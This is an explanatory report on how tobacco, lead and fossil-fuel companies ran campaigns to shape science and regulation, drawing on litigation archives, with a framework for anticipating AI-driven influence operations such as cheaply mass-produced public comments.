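# What industry campaigns to shape science and regulation predict about AI-driven influence operations

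## What is an influence campaign, and how do we know what companies did?

An industry campaign is a sustained, paid effort by companies or their trade bodies to shape science, public opinion or regulation about their products. Tobacco, lead and fossil-fuel companies ran such campaigns for much of the twentieth century, and lawsuits have since brought millions of their internal documents into public archives. The documents show how the companies worked and what held them back. They needed people to write letters, reputable scientists to put their names to papers, and silence from everyone who knew where the money came from. Artificial intelligence (AI) now makes some of that work very cheap. The old campaigns are therefore an imperfect guide to what AI-driven campaigns might do and which defences might still stop them.

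### Campaigns, operations and ordinary disagreement

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change beliefs or decisions while hiding who is behind it or how much support it has. An industry campaign is also an influence operation when a company pays for it and hides that fact. An oil company that spends ten years arguing against a fuel tax under its own name is running an industry campaign but not an influence operation. Governments with no product to defend also run influence operations, for example by using fake accounts during another country's election.

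Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means making a paid campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Drilled, an investigative climate outlet critical of the industries it covers, reports that publicists such as Ivy Lee helped set up protest groups during the coal and steel strikes of the late 1800s and early 1900s. These groups claimed to speak for miners eager to end the strikes. A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while an undisclosed interest funds or directs it. Drilled reports that fossil-fuel companies backed two such groups, the California Drivers Alliance and Washington Consumers for Sound Fuel Policy, to fight measures ranging from emissions rules to a carbon tax. Front groups often carry out astroturfing, but they can also pose as research institutes to gain scientific credibility rather than the appearance of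 public support.

Manufacturing doubt means promoting more uncertainty about a finding than the evidence warrants, in order to delay action. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, gave an example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Tobacco companies promoted a standard of evidence under which a study would have to find a larger effect to establish harm than to establish benefit. Under that standard, a modest rise in each person's risk from secondhand smoke could count as unproven, no matter how many people breathed it. The argument looked like a technical point about statistics, and the companies' planning behind it stayed private until lawsuits forced them to release their files.

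Open lobbying, in which a company argues for its interests under its own name, can be part of an industry campaign but involves no concealment. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limit on soot in 2024, states and industry groups challenged the rule in a federal appeals court and lost, as Utility Dive's *EPA’s tougher soot standard upheld in court* (2026) reports. Although a lawsuit is more formal than a meeting with a legislator, it was similarly open because everyone could see who was objecting.

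Honest scientific dissent is harder to separate from manufactured doubt, because the two can sound identical. EPA's slide presentation on the soot rule, *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2024), records that the agency's outside scientific advisers disagreed about the 24-hour limit, which stood at 35 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The majority wanted 25 to 30 and a minority wanted no change. EPA left the limit at 35. Open dissent can therefore coincide with the looser limit a paid campaign would want, and readers cannot tell from an argument's wording whether it came from honest dissent or a campaign. The two differ in motive and in whether the person arguing would give way to better evidence. Outsiders can rarely observe either, which is why the companies' private papers matter so much.

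### How a US rule is made, and where a campaign can act

An agency gets its powers from Congress. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set limits that protect health with an adequate margin of safety, to review them every five years, and to ignore cost when setting them. EPA starts with evidence of harm. It weighed thousands of studies for the soot rule, in assessments open to public comment and expert review, according to its *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024). Recent studies linked soot to ill health at levels below the existing annual limit of 12 micrograms, and the outside advisers agreed that EPA should lower the limit.

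Sometimes many rules depend on one formal finding. In 2009 EPA issued its "endangerment finding", which concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. When the agency rescinded the finding in February 2026, it also rescinded every greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP). States, cities and nonprofit groups have sued. Whatever the courts decide, the episode shows why a finding of harm is an attractive target for opponents of regulation, who don't have to fight the rules one by one if they defeat it.

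The agency then uses the evidence to draft a proposal. If the draft is significant because of its economic effects or the policy questions it raises, a White House office reviews it before the public sees it and reviews the final version later. Harvard EELP's *EELP Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) says a review generally takes no more than 90 days. After the first review, the agency begins notice and comment, in which it publishes the proposed rule and must consider the public's written comments before it decides. Comment periods usually run 30 to 60 days, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), though a complicated rule may get 180 days or more. EPA published its soot proposal in January 2023 and received nearly 700,000 written comments.

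An agency has to base its decision on the record, meaning the comments, data, expert opinion and facts that have accumulated, and not on how many people wrote in on each side. It also has to answer the major criticisms. For the soot rule this took a 158-page document, EPA's *Response to Comments* (2024), on top of the explanation that EPA printed with the rule. A comment can therefore matter by putting an argument or a dataset into the record that the agency must deal with, or by using up the agency's time. If comments raise issues that the proposal did not cover, the agency may publish a further proposal and take comments again.

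EPA announced its decision in February 2024, cutting the annual soot limit from 12 micrograms to 9. Congress can void a new rule if both houses vote to disapprove it and the president signs, or if both houses override a veto. People and companies that a rule harms can also go to court, where judges decide whether the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily. By the time the appeals court ruled on the soot limit, on 26 June 2026, EPA was under a new administration and wanted to abandon the rule. The court refused to let it, Daly (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot pollution*.

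Nearly three and a half years passed between the proposal and the ruling, and states will probably not have to meet the new limit before 2032. Delay can make a campaign worth its cost to the sponsor even if the sponsor never wins the argument. EPA put the cost of pollution controls at $590 million in 2032 and the benefits at $22 billion to $46 billion. On those figures, a year's delay would save whoever pays for the controls about $590 million, while the much larger loss would fall on people who mostly never knew that a rule was pending.

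| Stage | What a campaign can do |
|---|---|
| Evidence and finding of harm | Fund studies, dispute the existing ones, press for sympathetic experts on advisory panels |
| Drafting and White House review | Petition the agency, talk to officials informally, contest the estimates of cost |
| Comment period | Write openly, through front groups or as apparent citizens; ask for more time |
| Decision | Raise new issues that the agency must answer or that call for a second proposal |
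| Congress | Persuade both houses to void the rule |
| Court review | Argue that the agency lacked authority, skipped a step or ignored evidence |
| After the rule takes effect | Petition the agency to amend or revoke it |

### Where the documents come from

Most of what researchers know about the hidden side of these campaigns comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant internal documents. Discovery does not itself make documents public, but the tobacco settlements of the 1990s required the companies to release theirs. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) founded what is now the UCSF Industry Documents Library in 2002 to hold them, and the library has since added files from the opioid, drug, chemical, food and fossil-fuel industries. It holds over 26 million documents, according to its director, Tasker, in *UCSF Industry Documents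 Library 2025 Year in Review*. Most new documents still come from lawsuits. A 2023 settlement between several states and the e-cigarette maker Juul produced over two million of the library's documents, and litigation against the opioid maker Endo will add about four million more.

Employees also leak files, and journalists collect them. For example, the library holds more than 14,000 documents that a group of European reporters obtained about PFAS, a class of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Public-records requests are useful too, but they cover government files, so they tend to reveal what a company told officials rather than what its executives told each other.

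Open-government laws can also produce records, though not always in time for people to use them. In 2025 the US Department of Energy recruited five outside scientists to write a critical assessment of mainstream climate science, and EPA relied on their report when it proposed to rescind the endangerment finding. Two environmental groups sued over the panel's secrecy. According to Harvard EELP's timeline, the department released the panel's records in January 2026, after a court order. The public comment period on the proposal had closed the previous September, too early for anyone to cite the records.

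### What the archives leave out

Most of this evidence comes from tobacco companies. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* (Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues, 2014) found 361 health studies that had used internal company files up to April 2011. Of these, 325 (90%) used tobacco files and only 20 used drug-company files. Litigation had supplied documents to 97% of the studies, public-records requests to two studies, and a whistleblower to one. The collections have broadened since then, so a new count would probably be less lopsided. But the library's fossil-fuel archive opened in 2019 with only a little over 1,000 documents, according to DeSmog's *UCSF Adds Fossil Fuels To Industry Documents Library* (2019). The small size of that archive is not evidence that oil companies did less than tobacco companies.

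Even the tobacco industry's record has gaps. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* could say little about the past plans of Imperial Tobacco, JTI or Swedish Match, because the lawsuits that opened the archives did not involve them. *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China* had the same problem with British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary, which was not a defendant. Companies also withhold documents by claiming that they are confidential communications with lawyers, as *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes at Philip Morris. Tobacco companies have a history of destroying files, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its account of the industry's international network as conservative.

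Most of these gaps lead to undercounting, but selection by lawsuit is worse because it distorts the sample. The recorded campaigns are mostly American or passed through American courts, they belonged to companies rich enough to be worth suing, and by definition they failed to stay secret. A campaign that quietly blocked a rule in 1975 and never reached court left nothing in the archive. The record is therefore good evidence of how companies worked, but not of how often such campaigns succeed or are caught.

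The documents are also better evidence of intent than of effect. A memo can establish that a company planned to sway an expert committee, but not that the committee would otherwise have written something different. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* documents extensive coordination among company scientists, lawyers and executives, but acknowledges that the written record cannot prove that this changed the outcome. Claims of success also call for caution, because a publicist writing to a client has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

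Effects are easier to establish when a company's internal records can be compared with public ones. Bero told the National Academies workshop about 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which the company never published. Comparing the internal reports with the journals shows exactly what doctors did not get to read. Most attempts to influence public opinion cannot be checked this way.

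### Language models, agents and the method of inference

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that writes, summarises and converses. It is trained to predict the next piece of text over an enormous body of writing, then trained further to follow instructions, so the same model can draft a legal objection or a worried parent's letter on request. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Most current agents are language models connected to things like a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The model takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action. In an influence campaign, an agent can write letters quickly and also look up the addresses, send the letters and deal with the replies.

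To apply lessons from old campaigns to these new tools, it helps to identify each tactic's limiting input. This is the scarce resource, such as labour, credentials, secrecy or access, that determined how far a company could take the tactic. If AI makes that resource easy to obtain, the tactic grows until something else becomes scarce. That new limit is where to look for both the likely scale of the problem and a possible defence.

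In an example with invented figures, a campaign has $10,000 to spend on letters to an agency during a comment period. Writing one distinct, believable letter costs $4 of somebody's time, and finding a real person willing to sign it costs $1, so the money buys 2,000 letters. In general, a budget *B* buys *B*/(*w* + *s*) letters, where *w* is the cost of writing one and *s* the cost of a signature. If a language model reduces *w* to almost nothing, the total rises towards *B*/*s*, or 10,000 letters, five times as many, and signatures become the limit. AI agents might then make signatures cheap as well, by recruiting signers automatically or inventing them. But the agency still may not decide by counting letters, so the ten-thousandth letter making the same point adds very little, and new arguments or datasets become the limit instead.

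This reasoning can go wrong if it misidentifies what limited a campaign. A company may have stopped at 2,000 letters because that was enough, in which case cheaper writing would lower its bill without changing its behaviour. Budgets and staffing memos in the archives can sometimes show what the limit was, but often they will not. Costs also fall for the agency receiving the letters, since it can use the same models to group and summarise them. The bigger change may be in who campaigns. The 2,000 letters that used to cost $10,000 now cost about $2,000, so a small trade body or one determined individual who could never have hired a public relations firm may be able to afford them.

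## What did the tobacco companies do, and what stopped them?

The tobacco files are the fullest record of what limited an industry campaign and what ended it. In December 1953 the American cigarette companies had plenty of money and long experience of advertising, but they had nobody whom worried smokers would believe. Several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and that month researchers reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice had produced tumours in more than half of them.

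### The plan of December 1953

Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, called the heads of the other companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December. The executives had avoided such meetings since 1939 because of a price-fixing case. Every major company except Liggett attended. The historian Allan Brandt reconstructed the meeting from the papers of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton in his written testimony for the U.S. Department of Justice (*United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D.*).

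The tobacco companies wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature", according to a Hill and Knowlton memo quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, and had in mind a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information". John Hill, who ran the firm and had quit smoking for his health in the early 1940s, thought a committee that merely called the harms unproven would look self-interested. He advised the companies to sponsor research, and they agreed to form a Tobacco Industry Research Committee instead. Brandt explains in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that Hill distrusted advertising because readers knew it was self-interested, whereas scientists had a reputation for being disinterested. Hill also rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety. His staff began looking for scientists who already doubted the link with cancer.

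Sugar companies had already set up a similar research foundation in 1943, and according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954. Hill's plan also required the companies to stop competing on health claims, because a company that advertised a safer cigarette would have conceded that the others were dangerous.

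In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", written by Hill and Knowlton executives, in 448 newspapers. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* estimates that it reached about 43 million people. The companies said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that the authorities disagreed about what did. They called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into every aspect of smoking and health, led by a nationally respected scientist and overseen by a board of independent advisers.

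### What the research committee paid for

The committee's office was one floor below Hill and Knowlton's in the Empire State Building. W.T. Hoyt, who ran the committee day to day, came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific background. The first chairman was Timothy Hartnett, the retired president of Brown and Williamson. The day after the Plaza meeting, Hartnett had named one of the hardest problems ahead: "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop".

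The companies chose Clarence Cook Little, a biologist and former university president who called himself "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships", as scientific director of their research committee. He already leaned towards inborn causes of cancer, so the companies didn't have to tell him what to conclude. In 1959 he listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Very little of the money went to studying what cigarette smoke does to the body. The bias lay in which questions got funded, so a study of heredity and cancer could be sound and its author honest. TobaccoTactics puts the industry's declared spending on the committee and its successor at over $300 million in about 40 years. The companies publicised the spending because spending so much without finding proof of harm suggested that there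 was none to find.

The companies' own chemists were finding plenty of evidence linking cigarettes to cancer. Alan Rodgman of R.J. Reynolds isolated cancer-causing compounds from the smoke of Camel cigarettes in 1956, and in 1962 he told his employer that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". Three British tobacco scientists who toured American companies and laboratories in 1958 reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

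Some outside scientists did doubt the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, pointed out that studies of hospital patients and volunteers could mislead. R.A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, suggested that an inherited trait might lead some people both to smoke and to develop cancer. These objections were reasonable, and epidemiologists answered them with further studies. The companies kept repeating them after that, and eventually hired both men as consultants. In this case manufactured doubt began as honest dissent, and the companies used their money to prolong it and bring it to a much larger audience.

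Historians and lawyers still disagree about how much doubt was reasonable at the time. Brandt testified for the U.S. Department of Justice that scientists had reached a substantial consensus during the 1950s. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the judgment that eventually went against the companies, dated the consensus to 1964. Forster, Bowden and colleagues, in *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, found the committee's review of the published studies reasonably comprehensive and unbiased, which is some evidence that the committee was not only a front. But their finding doesn't cover what Little told the press, and if his staff were reading the studies fairly, he had less excuse for dismissing them.

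By the late 1950s the companies wanted to respond more aggressively than a research body properly could. In 1958 they created the Tobacco Institute to lobby and argue for them. This kept Little, in the words of the institute's lawyer, "inviolate and untainted in his ivory tower". The lawyers also wanted him there because they hoped to use him as a witness. The two bodies worked well together. In November 1959 Surgeon General Leroy Burney, the government's chief public health doctor, published an article naming smoking as the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer. Hill and Knowlton had learned its contents in advance, and reporters received rebuttals from Little and the institute's president in time to print them alongside the news.

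### The 1964 report and what followed it

Burney's successor, Luther Terry, set up a panel that the companies would find hard to attack. He listed about 150 experts, none known to have taken a public position on smoking. He then let several health organisations and the Tobacco Institute strike off any name without giving a reason. Five of the ten members he appointed smoked cigarettes, cigars or pipes at least occasionally. The panel did no new research, left policy to others and finished in just over a year.

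The companies had been demanding a kind of proof that would have required deliberately giving people cancer. The panel instead set out five criteria for calling smoking a cause of a disease: whether different kinds of study agreed, how strong the association was, how closely smoking and the disease went together, whether the smoking came first, and whether the result fitted the known biology. The link between smoking and lung cancer in men met all five. The panel estimated that the average smoker's risk of lung cancer was nine to ten times a non-smoker's, and the heavy smoker's at least twenty times.

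After the Surgeon General's report appeared in January 1964, the companies had little chance of persuading most scientists, but they could still try to influence smokers, legislators and juries. Later that month George Weissman of Philip Morris proposed offering smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". According to SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking*, he also suggested seeking a mild federal labelling law before the states could write their own. Congress passed one in 1965, and it barred states from requiring different health warnings on packs.

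The best-known sentence in the archives, which begins "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown and Williamson marketing proposal that recommended doubt as the most effective way to counter what the public already knew about smoking. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, this was only one company's plan for putting arguments about health into cigarette advertisements, which the company then tested on focus groups. A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, is better evidence of an industry-wide policy. SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* quotes him describing a single strategy, nearly twenty years old, of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

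Meanwhile, lawyers took over much of the research. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* recounts that the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and that industry lawyers made many of its funding decisions from 1966. Between 1972 and 1991, the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects". Brown and Williamson's general counsel explained in 1978 that some of these were meant to find scientists who would testify for the industry. The lawyers' involvement also helped the companies keep reports out of discovery.

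### Secondhand smoke

The companies could tell smokers that they had chosen to take the risk, but they couldn't say that to a waiter or a smoker's child who breathed secondhand smoke. In 1978 pollsters at the Roper Organization advised the Tobacco Institute to develop and publicise medical evidence that secondhand smoke was harmless. Three years later the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study that linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer.

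Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Between 1989 and 1993, it gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by scientific advisers, and 70% of those projects were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4.0 million to projects reviewed by a board of tobacco executives, and almost two-thirds of those were about secondhand smoke. Bero suggests that the first group gave the companies credibility and the second gave them data for hearings. One study concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, and witnesses cited it before several government agencies until a congressional subcommittee found that its data had been altered and fabricated.

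The industry also recruited scientists abroad, often through the law firm Covington and Burling. Notes of a 1988 meeting in London describe a plan for teams in each major region that would review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive". To answer Hirayama, the companies commissioned a study of Japanese couples, which Covington and Burling managed. The published version named an industry consultant as its only author and acknowledged money from tobacco companies, but did not mention the role of their lawyers and scientist. One of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, later found that the article left out results that contradicted its argument. Reviews by authors with industry ties were also far more likely than other reviews to call secondhand smoke harmless.

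In Washington, Philip Morris aimed to delay the EPA's assessment of secondhand smoke. Its strategy, which it called "sand in the gears", held up the assessment for two and a half years, until December 1992 (Landman and Glantz 2009). Part of the delay probably came from the volume of industry comments the agency had to consider. Some of the criticisms were valid, and the agency improved the report in response. The industry then won a court ruling against the assessment on procedural grounds in 1998, and the dispute over it lasted until 2002.

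A cigarette company would have had little credibility leading a campaign for better science under its own name. In 1993 APCO, a public relations firm working for Philip Morris, launched The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, a front group that took up many industries' complaints about regulation. This made secondhand smoke look like one dispute among many, alongside those over biotechnology, nuclear waste and global warming. Other industries did share some of tobacco's interests in regulation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, for example, wrote the first draft of a set of "good epidemiological practices" that Philip Morris later promoted in Europe.

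Philip Morris's version of the rule would have had officials disregard any finding of less than a doubling of risk. A large European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by 16%. The rule would have excluded that result but not the tenfold risk from smoking itself, which the industry had by then lost the argument over.

### Leaks, lawsuits and the settlement

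Smokers had been suing since 1954, but for forty years they had almost no success. The companies made each case so expensive that few people could afford to continue, as the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* describes. Jurors also tended to think smokers had only themselves to blame. In 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue for what it had spent treating sick smokers. A state could afford a long case and was not responsible for people's decision to smoke.

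By then Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing Brown and Williamson, had stolen confidential documents. Mississippi's attorney general and a lawyer working with him passed them to Congress, according to PBS Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. An unknown sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" also sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at UCSF. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive, although Brown and Williamson's general counsel had written that it was in one of the documents, a memo from July 1963.

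Researchers introduced the files to doctors in July 1995, in a series of papers that opened with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Jeffrey Wigand, Brown and Williamson's former head of research, testified against the company that autumn. In 1997 Liggett, which had stayed away from the Plaza Hotel meeting in 1953, broke the industry's common front after more than forty years. It settled with a group of states, admitted that smoking was addictive and agreed to hand over documents.

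Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield took their case furthest, fighting the companies for millions of pages of internal files and going to trial. The companies settled in May 1998. They agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million, and they opened the documents to the public. That November, the attorneys general of 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, in which the companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, put their documents online and dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco documents.

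The states had nearly won more than the final settlement gave them. A June 1997 deal led to a Senate bill that would have given the Food and Drug Administration broad powers over tobacco, set aside $2.5 billion a year for prevention, and fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall fast enough. The bill failed in 1998, and the settlement included none of these terms. Congress gave the agency powers over tobacco in 2009.

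### The racketeering judgment

The federal government sued in 1999 under a racketeering law written with organised crime in mind. To win, it had to prove that the companies had acted together in a continuing scheme. The campaign had depended on the companies' early coordination, which therefore became evidence against them. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler traced the scheme to 1953 and ruled for the government on most of its fraud claims in a 1,683-page opinion.

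Kessler's remedies were milder than her findings. An appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the government could not use this law to take the companies' past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar", to keep releasing their litigation documents for 15 years, and to publish corrective statements on topics including addiction and the harm from secondhand smoke. The appeals court upheld nearly all of this in May 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The companies kept fighting over the statements, which newspapers and television stations first carried in November 2017. In 2022, the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *Sixteen Year Anniversary of Final Ruling in U.S. vs Philip Morris* still listed the version for shops as "coming soon".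 Retailers began displaying it in 2023.

In the table below, the first smoking rate comes from a Gallup poll and the others from the federal government's National Health Interview Survey.

| Step | Date | Years after the Plaza meeting | US adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Statement | January 1954 | 0 | about 45% |
| Surgeon General's report | January 1964 | 10 | 42% (1965) |
| Brown and Williamson leak | 1994 | 40 | about 25% |
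| Master Settlement Agreement | November 1998 | 45 | 24% |
| Racketeering judgment | August 2006 | 53 | 21% |
| Corrective statements in newspapers | November 2017 | 64 | 14% |
| Corrective statements in shops | 2023 | 70 | about 11% |

More than half of the fall in smoking since 1965 came before the companies' secret files leaked. Health warnings, taxes and limits on smoking in public probably caused much of that early fall. The figures cannot show how much faster smoking would have fallen if the companies had told the truth in 1954. The courts acted late, and the companies did not sign the settlement until 44 years after the Frank Statement.

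### What the defeat left standing

The companies stayed in business and raised cigarette prices to help cover the payments. Most states spent little of the money on preventing smoking. Kessler found in 2006 that the fraud was still going on, eight years after the companies had agreed to dissolve the bodies that ran much of it. Philip Morris had started an outside research programme in 2000, structured much like the Center for Indoor Air Research. Three of the programme's six scientific advisers had ties to the old centre.

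Some of the campaign's work had become law. Philip Morris helped to organise support for a 1998 US measure that lets outsiders request the data behind federally funded research, but not industry-funded research. It did the same for the Data Quality Act of 2000, which lets companies challenge the information that agencies rely on. In Europe, British American Tobacco worked through a Brussels think tank to press for rules requiring officials to weigh the cost to business before acting on a health risk. According to an analysis in Bero's chapter, this effort contributed to changes in the EU's treaty in 1997. The American settlement and Kessler's judgment did not change any of these rules.

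In court, the companies reversed their defence. According to the historian Robert Proctor, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), they now argued that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, though nobody had proof, so a smoker who started in 1962 had only himself to blame. Outside court, many of the industry's older methods survived. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) lists front groups, political lobbying and paid research among its current tactics, despite a World Health Organization treaty that tells governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry.

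## What did the lead industry do, and what stopped it?

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923 and was used on American roads until the end of 1995. Regulators ended its use there, helped by the catalytic converter, which lead destroys. Leaked files played little role, and the makers of leaded petrol never faced a settlement like the tobacco industry's. Paint companies also sold lead, and a long-running lawsuit over lead paint ended only in 2019.

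### The refinery deaths and the conference

In 1921 chemists at General Motors (GM) found that tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", the premature ignition that was spoiling its new high-performance engine. GM and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and sales literature. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter by Needleman and Gee in a European Environment Agency report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Herbert Needleman had spent years in conflict with the industry, so he was not a neutral historian.

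In late October 1924, five workers at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey died within days of each other, and another 35 had severe symptoms. The first man to die had hallucinated and run around the plant believing people were coming for him. At least six more workers died at the DuPont and GM plants. New York banned sales of leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal tests that found no danger to the public. GM had paid for the tests, on terms that let Ethyl approve drafts before publication. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, called the tests inadequate because the bureau had exposed too few animals for too short a time.

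Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference in Washington that month. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that he told the participants no federal law allowed him to control the product, even if it proved harmful. The companies could therefore sell it without anyone's permission, but they still had to reassure experts and the public. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God", while Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the government noticed.

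The meeting ended in less than seven hours without the discussion of alternatives that Cumming had planned. In 1921, GM's own chemist, Thomas Midgley, had driven to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised the fuel. But by April 1925, he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were insisting that only tetraethyl lead would work.

At the conference's request, Cumming appointed a committee of seven experts to investigate at public expense. It had seven months and studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, but warned that longer exposure might reveal chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service declined to pay for more research, on the advice of Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical consultant, who thought "the industry most concerned" should pay. Sales resumed in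 1926, and for about forty years almost all the research on leaded petrol was the industry's own.

### Kehoe's argument

GM had hired Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati, in 1924 to investigate the poisonings at its plant. The lead industry then built him a laboratory and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year from the university. He also became Ethyl's medical director and led several professional societies. He defended leaded petrol with a claim about nature, a claim about dose and a rule about the burden of proof.

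He claimed that lead was a normal part of the human body. At GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, he had found it even in workers who did not handle the additive. When critics objected that everyone in the plant had been exposed, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. He also claimed, based on experiments on volunteers, that the body gets rid of about as much lead as it takes in.

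Kehoe also held that lead did no harm below a threshold. He told the Senate in 1966 that poisoning had not been found in young children below about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. He used "poisoning" to mean symptoms that a doctor could diagnose, so a child who had lost a few points of IQ but seemed healthy would not have counted.

Finally, he put the burden of proof on the critics. He promised the 1925 conference that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but said nobody should discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinion". The promise carried little risk for the company. As Nriagu explains, drawing on Alan Loeb's work, Ethyl would be vindicated if the fuel proved safe, and if it proved dangerous, the proof would take so long that the company could sell it for years first.

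In 1925 the critics had very little evidence about the public's exposure, and asking for more before banning a useful product was not dishonest in itself. But the companies asking for data also paid for nearly all of it, and anyone who wanted to dispute Kehoe's conclusions had to start from his measurements. Kehoe wrote to his university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information on this subject".

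Kehoe didn't have to falsify anything to get the answer his sponsors wanted, because his measurements had a flaw that would have been hard for outsiders to find. The farmers in Mexico ate from lead-glazed dishes, so they had been exposed to lead, as the Dayton workers had. Comparing the two groups therefore couldn't reveal any harm common to both. Ordinary laboratories also had lead in their air, instruments and chemicals, which raised the readings for every sample.

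Controlling this small field was also cheap. Kettering opened the laboratory with an initial gift of $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and GM, whereas the tobacco companies later spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a field full of independent cancer researchers. Official bodies repeated the lead industry's conclusions. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, calling it "entirely safe" to the health of motorists and the public.

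### How Patterson found the error

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), began studying lead contamination while working out the age of the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in rock, but contamination kept spoiling his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air, purified water and chemicals, and staff in gowns and masks. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes how he came to see the contamination as a discovery in its own right, because if lead was getting into everything he touched, it was also getting into people.

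Clean methods allowed Patterson to investigate natural lead levels. Over the years he measured lead in deep-sea tuna, ancient mummies and dated layers of Greenland ice. In a 1965 paper he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He proposed calling such levels "typical" rather than "normal", because a level could be common without being natural or safe. Later estimates were higher. Rice (1990), in *The Health Effects of Environmental Lead Exposure*, cites a National Academy of Sciences figure of 500 times the prehistoric level for lead in bone.

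Kehoe and Patterson could draw opposite conclusions from the same measurement of lead in air because they compared it with different baselines. City air in the 1960s contained about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre. Kehoe had put the safe level at about 100 micrograms, so the air seemed to have a huge margin of safety. Patterson estimated that the level before industry was 0.0005 micrograms, which meant that lead in city air had risen 2,000-fold.

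Patterson had undermined the claim that ordinary lead levels were natural, but he had not shown that they were making anyone ill. He argued that harm increased continuously with dose, which was plausible but still needed testing in people. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publication, confident that other scientists would refute it.

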